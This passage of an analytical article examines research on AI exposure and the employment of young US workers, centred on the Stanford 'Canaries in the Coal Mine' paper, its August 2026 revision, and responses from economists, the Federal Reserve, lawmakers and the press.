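In July 2026 McCrory published an essay on X summarizing 18 months of Anthropic's economic research. He wrote that Anthropic's economists "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market," according to Lichtenberg. Unemployment was low, job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and workers in exposed jobs had not fared worse than others. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. One reason he gave was that Claude could not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's database.

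McCrory also wrote that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year, which he called consistent with the Stanford paper. This does not conflict with his finding on national unemployment because these workers are such a small group.

McCrory's essay is harder to reconcile with the forecast by Amodei, his chief executive. Fortune presented the essay as a rebuttal. Both men could be right, since McCrory's prediction runs only to July 2027 and Amodei's range extends to 2030 or beyond, but McCrory's prediction is incompatible with the fast end of that range. His findings also weaken Casilli's suspicion that Anthropic's research serves to promote alarming claims about its products, though reassuring results could also benefit a company facing public anxiety about jobs.

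### The Federal Reserve

Three weeks after the paper came out, a reporter asked Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, whether AI was already reducing demand for workers. Powell said it was "probably a factor," particularly for young people leaving college, but not the main one, according to the transcript in MNI's *September Fed Press Conference Q&A* (2025). He called his view "a bit of a guess" and did not name the paper. A journalist again made the connection, by mentioning a Stanford study in Gizmodo's article about his remarks.

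Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, cited the paper in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), a speech he gave on February 17, 2026. He summarized its main result in one sentence, without giving a number, and named the paper in a footnote. Unlike many news reports, he explained that employment of young workers in more exposed occupations had declined relative to both young workers in less exposed fields and experienced workers in the same occupations. He said AI "may be starting to adversely affect some groups" but had not yet had a substantial effect on total employment or unemployment.

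Barr set out three scenarios for AI. In the first, businesses adopt it gradually and most workers adjust. In the second, a "jobless boom," AI replaces many professional and service workers and causes widespread unemployment, much as Amodei has warned. In the third, progress stalls. Barr considered the evidence so far, including the Stanford paper, more consistent with gradual adoption, although that evidence did not rule out the extreme scenarios later. Rogelberg's article had used the paper's finding to suggest that fears of mass automation were coming true. Barr's reading fits the evidence better, because the decline in employment was confined to the youngest workers and total employment kept growing.

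He still thought the finding mattered for policy. People who start their careers in a weak labor market can earn less for years, so even a temporary fall in hiring could do lasting harm. He wanted society to start considering investing in training, new jobs and help for people looking for work, though he admitted that the record of such efforts was "not encouraging."

Barr did not see AI as a reason to cut interest rates. He argued that central banks can respond to a temporary downturn but not to a permanent change in which workers employers need, and that it can be hard to tell the two apart as they happen. This distinction matters in the dispute between the Stanford researchers and Google's economists over why employment among young workers declined. Lower interest rates could help reverse the decline if high rates caused most of it, but they would do much less if AI was the cause.

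### Congress, the World Bank and California

Some members of Congress have relied on Amodei's forecast rather than on measured changes in employment. Senator Josh Hawley cited the forecast to justify a bill he introduced with Senator Mark Warner, according to Built In. The bill would require the Department of Labor to publish a quarterly report on AI-related job losses. An October 2025 Senate report also used the forecast and included a scenario in which unemployment exceeded 61 percent (GlobeSt, 2025).

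Amodei's forecast changed as others repeated it. A report from Rep. Foushee's office (2025) said that "industry leaders" predict AI may eliminate up to half of entry-level jobs over the next decade. This version doubles Amodei's longest time frame and drops the words "white-collar," so it covers far more jobs, including many that current AI can hardly affect.

PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, linked the Stanford paper itself to legislation. It accurately described the decline as relative to the young workers' peers, and wrote that such early indicators had prompted lawmakers to consider further measures, including bills to expand job training. This is PYMNTS's account of the lawmakers' motives, which is weaker evidence of the paper's influence than a citation by the lawmakers themselves.

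Senator Jim Banks took a position close to the Stanford authors' at a hearing in July 2026. He said in remarks published by Sen. Banks's office (2026) that entry-level hiring was "somewhat weaker," but that AI was only one of several causes and mass displacement had not begun. He and Senator John Hickenlooper are promoting a bill that would add questions about AI use at work to federal surveys, according to Banks's office.

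Brynjolfsson and his coauthors have also asked for better data. Ruyu Chen presented their slides, which the World Bank hosts, at a conference on January 29, 2026. In the slides, they report the 16 percent relative decline from the paper's November version but caution that other changes in the economy could explain the slowdown. They describe AI's effect on total employment as "likely small right now." Chen listed faster public statistics and data on which firms have adopted AI among the next steps.

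Chandar prepared a similar presentation dated July 15, 2026. The website of California's 13th State Senate District hosts the slides, which do not name the event or the audience. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, labels the findings "Correlations, not causal" and notes that exposure to AI does not mean displacement by it. Between November 2022 and April 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 19 percent more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. He then showed how this gap changes when the comparison accounts for other differences between occupations:

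| Difference accounted for | How much slower the most exposed jobs grew |
|---|---|
| None | 19 percent |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 19 percent |
| Whether the work can be done remotely | 17 percent |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | 16 percent |
| Share of workers with a college education | 10 percent |
| All of the above | 9 percent |

The adjustment for education matters most. Exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates, and young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with more graduates, even when exposure was the same. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap almost in half.

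The 9 percent doesn't measure AI's effect either. Adjusting for education removes part of that effect if AI reduced demand for young graduates, and 9 percent may still be too high if another cause is missing from the list. Chandar concluded that junior hiring seemed to have slowed, mostly in exposed jobs, and said the team was still "collecting evidence on how much is AI vs other factors."

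## The August 2026 revision and the response to it

### The public dashboard

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research put the paper's main charts online as the Canaries Dashboard, which they update every month. It follows 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers when ChatGPT came out. The Lab says that the charts show a correlation between AI exposure and employment, not a causal link, and that the sample does not represent the whole US labor market.

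Fortune covered the first release, whose data ran to April 2026, in *‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg reported that employment of early-career workers was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year in highly exposed occupations and growing by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment over the latest year fell by only 0.2 percent in the most exposed occupations and rose by only 0.1 percent in the least exposed.

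Fortune took its headline from Brynjolfsson, who told the magazine, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." He was claiming that the pattern had lasted, not that AI had caused it. Lichtenberg went further, writing that AI was "eliminating the on-ramp" and that the pattern had survived every major counter-argument. Less than seven weeks later, the authors published a test in which the pattern only partly held up.

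The dashboard also compares men and women. Since ChatGPT's release, the gap in annual employment growth between the least and most exposed jobs has been similar for young women (5.8 percentage points) and young men (5.2 points). But in the latest year that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes, young women's employment fell by 5.4 percent in the most exposed jobs and by 3.6 percent in the least exposed, so AI exposure can explain little of the decline.

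### The new headline number

Brynjolfsson and colleagues released the revised paper on August 12. The first of their six facts is now that there has been no widespread job displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the ADP analysis sample grew about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile.

The second figure, 19 percent, compares the more and less exposed jobs. Over the same period, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If each group had started with 100 workers, the exposed group would now have 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 it would have if it had kept pace with the other group. About half of this kept-pace shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

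The exposed occupations employed about 57 percent of the age group in November 2022, so their 11 percent decline lowered the group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in the other occupations offset about 4 percentage points of that loss, leaving the total 2 percent lower.

### Why 13 and 19 percent are not comparable

The headline figures of 13 percent in August 2025 and 16 percent in November 2025 were within-firm estimates, whereas the revision's 19 percent compares raw headcounts across the whole sample. The change from 13 to 19 percent therefore does not show that the decline grew by almost half in a year. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary published with the revision, gives like-for-like figures for the kept-pace shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026.

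The within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs moved in the opposite direction. In Appendix L, Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the August 2025 firm-size filters to the new data. The table shows the results in log points, with the kept-pace shortfall for comparison. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real difference.

| Data through | Most exposed quintile, within firms | Fourth quintile, within firms | Kept-pace shortfall |
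|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | 15 percent |
| June 2026 | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | 19 percent |

The estimate behind the original headline has more than halved and is no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for the next quintile has held steady. With looser filters, which include smaller firms, both estimates are significant, at −6.8 and −11.3 log points respectively.

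The authors attribute the change mainly to better data processing. They improved the matching of ADP's job codes to the exposure scores and filled in missing occupations from workers' own records. Filling in occupations partly addresses the early complaint that the study ignored the 30 percent of workers without a job title. The within-firm estimate changed, while the raw patterns stayed nearly the same.

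The original estimate of −11.7 log points could still be right, because a p-value of 0.26 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −15 to +4, which includes it. But the revision weakens the argument that had most impressed reporters in 2025, that the decline persisted even inside firms. The second most exposed group now shows a larger decline than the most exposed group, which is also awkward, although the estimates are too imprecise to establish which group declined more.

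In their introduction, Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that they changed the headline measure because the new one is simpler and "requires no modeling choices." That slightly overstates the case, since they still had to choose to compare the top two quintiles with the bottom three. Unlike the old measure, the new one also does not control for shocks that hit whole firms. In their summary, they acknowledge that the sensitivity of the within-firm results raises "legitimate questions" about AI's role and about how well the findings generalize.

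Readers who want to compare the versions have to email the Lab for the old ones, according to the web page for "Canaries in the Coal Mine." In the August 2025 text, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not explain how they got from 12 log points to 13 percent.

### Education

Controlling for education shrinks the gap in young workers' employment growth more than any other control, as it had in Chandar's July slides. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main regression, which uses firms present since 2018, controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points, and the remaining gap is significant only at the 10 percent level. Among firms present since 2021, the gap falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points and is no longer statistically significant.

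The authors treat the two results as the ends of a range. The larger one is the better guide if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and the smaller one if young graduates were struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It isn't possible to tell from the data which reading is right, partly because the groups overlap so little. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent graduates.

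The better evidence against a purely educational explanation is still that exposed young workers also fell behind in occupations with few graduates. In 2025, "Canaries in the Coal Mine" reported this divergence for workers up to age 40, but the revision reports it only up to age 30.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to test their explanation for why young workers would suffer first. They had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate 7,514 job titles on how much each relies on knowledge that can be written down and on knowledge that comes from experience. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on written knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely more on experience. But the result for young workers is not statistically significant after accounting for education, so it adds little to the education results.

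The contrast between types of AI use holds up better, at least in part. The 2025 comparison was hard to interpret because some occupations hardly appeared in Claude conversations. The revision includes total use, automation and complementary usage (the new name for augmentation) in the same regression. Occupations one standard deviation higher in automation had about 10 percentage points less growth in employment of young workers, or about 8 points with newer usage data. Complementary usage had no clear relationship with employment of young workers in either set of usage data, and was associated with slightly faster growth only among workers over 40.

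### Trends before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues (2026) found that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT, and the revision also shows changes before its release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as office work held up better during the pandemic. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 took it below its 2018–2019 level.

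The authors argue that a return to normal should have stopped once the pandemic gain was gone, which is a reasonable objection to the simplest version of the overhiring explanation. But by their numbers, the decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. Exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly two and a half years before the release and 17 points in the following three and a half. Something other than generative AI caused the earlier loss, and it may have continued after November 2022.

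### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler offer remote work as a rival explanation. New hires may be harder to train remotely, and the jobs people can do from home are often those most exposed to AI. Using online career profiles and job postings, they found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP data and got the opposite result. Between 2019 and 2025, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.06 percentage points for each standard deviation of an occupation's AI exposure. When they accounted for remote work, the estimated decline was larger, at 1.52 points, and remote work itself no longer predicted a decline.

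In this replication, Lambert and Schindler identified junior workers by the seniority of their roles, whereas the Stanford team used age, so the disagreement could come from the definition as well as the data. The same regression also shows a difference of 0.59 points in 2018, before ChatGPT was released. The later estimates are much larger, but AI exposure evidently also reflects other differences between occupations.

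### A weak market for new hires

Other economists see a general problem with hiring. According to Lichtenberg, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management attributed young people's difficulties to a "low-hire, low-fire" market and asked where the AI jobs crisis was. When companies hire and dismiss few people, most workers keep their jobs, but people looking for a first job struggle to find one.

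The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, also blamed a low hiring rate. Its *Class of 2026* noted that unemployment had risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, and concluded that AI was unlikely to be driving the weakness. This is a good argument against treating AI as the main cause of young people's unemployment, but a weaker one against the Stanford finding, which includes exposed jobs that don't require a degree.

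The revision supports part of the hiring explanation. Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed across age groups and exposure levels. Departures fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that firms hired fewer of these workers rather than pushing more of them out. They also cite a California study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

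A general slowdown could still hurt exposed occupations more, because more of their workers enter the job market after college, at 22 or later. The authors answer that the same divergence appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, though the younger group is small and its numbers are volatile. This makes it less likely that the divergence is just a mechanical effect of slow hiring, but it doesn't explain why employers cut hiring more in exposed jobs.

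### Whether national data show the same pattern

In August 2025 the authors had encouraged comparisons with the American Community Survey, whose 2024 results were due that October. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the ADP sample grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the survey, it grew only 2.2 points less. The survey estimate's 95 percent confidence interval, from −5.5 to +1.1 points, includes zero but not the ADP figure.

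Brynjolfsson and colleagues then limited the survey to full-time civilian employees, to match ADP more closely, and broke the gap down by sector:

| Sector | Gap in the national survey (points) | Gap in the ADP sample (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 | −8.0 |
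| Goods production | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| All sectors | −1.9 | −13.2 |

The agreement in the first row is striking because these are the industries where people most expect AI to affect office work. The disagreement in education, health and public administration is equally striking. Part of it may come from the Census Bureau's revised population estimates, which changed how much weight each respondent receives. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey grows to 4.2 points, still less than a third of the gap in ADP's data.

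The ADP sample also leaves out firms founded after its starting date and includes few firms with under ten employees. If young people moved from established companies to startups, the payroll data would show a job loss that hadn't occurred in the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the size of the divergence "appears specific to the ADP sample" and warn against applying it to the whole economy. The 19 percent figure therefore covers only workers at certain ADP clients, and the headline omits this limit.

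### The Census Bureau study

Government employment records offer stronger support than the survey. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper (Tucker, 2026), used records that link workers to their employers. These don't give occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, statistically adjusted employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It remained stable in less exposed industries.

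A drop in hiring caused most of the decline. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce was smaller. A firm with 100 employees that hires 10 people a year has the same hiring rate as a firm with 80 employees that hires 8.

Tucker also tested the interest-rate explanation that Google's economists had proposed. Highly exposed industries were not especially sensitive to unexpected rate changes, but those changes could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment among young workers through mid-2025, more than the Stanford team's own interest-rate control suggested.

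Tucker's study confirms that young workers also lost ground in exposed parts of the economy beyond ADP's clients. The timing of the decline is harder to reconcile with an AI explanation. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have reorganized around it. The Stanford authors had already conceded in February that the early declines were probably due partly to other causes. Some of Tucker's estimates also show trends shifting around the start of the pandemic.

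### Opposite headlines from the same research

In the title of their summary, the authors reported no widespread displacement but a wider gap for young workers. Press coverage tended to lead with one of these findings. In June, a Fortune headline had credited Brynjolfsson with spotting an "AI entry-level jobs crisis" early. In August, the Washington Post reported that he considered an AI "job apocalypse" unlikely, and Slashdot excerpted the article under the title *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*.

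The first version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine" had already reported that total employment was growing, so the word "now" in Slashdot's headline suggests a change of mind that the paper doesn't show. The revision changed the order of the findings. The article also included Brynjolfsson's prediction that demand for senior programmers would stay high. That forecast is his own, as the revised paper explicitly makes no predictions.

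GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) made a different mistake by drawing a conclusion about unemployment from payroll records, which can't measure it because they count only people with jobs. It also presented the 6 percent growth in the ADP sample as growth in US employment, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the sample grew faster than employment in national statistics.

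### Studies of firms that adopt AI

The dashboard is now used as a source separately from the paper. SIEPR used the dashboard's data in a policy brief to show young customer service workers falling behind older ones. In October, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described the declines in employment among young workers in exposed occupations as deepening, in the same words it had used in July. More months of the same data can show whether the gap lasts, but not what causes it.

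For that, researchers would like to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. The Stanford team can't do this because ADP removes firms' identities from the team's current data. Instead, the team grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. But states that use Claude heavily may also have larger technology industries, where firms had other reasons to cut hiring.

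The Stanford revision cites *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026), by Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink, on the difficulties of comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't. Companies that choose AI may already have been growing or shrinking for other reasons, and researchers often measure adoption poorly. Some firms may stop hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to do the work later. An adopter may also take customers from its competitors, so jobs disappear at firms that never used AI.
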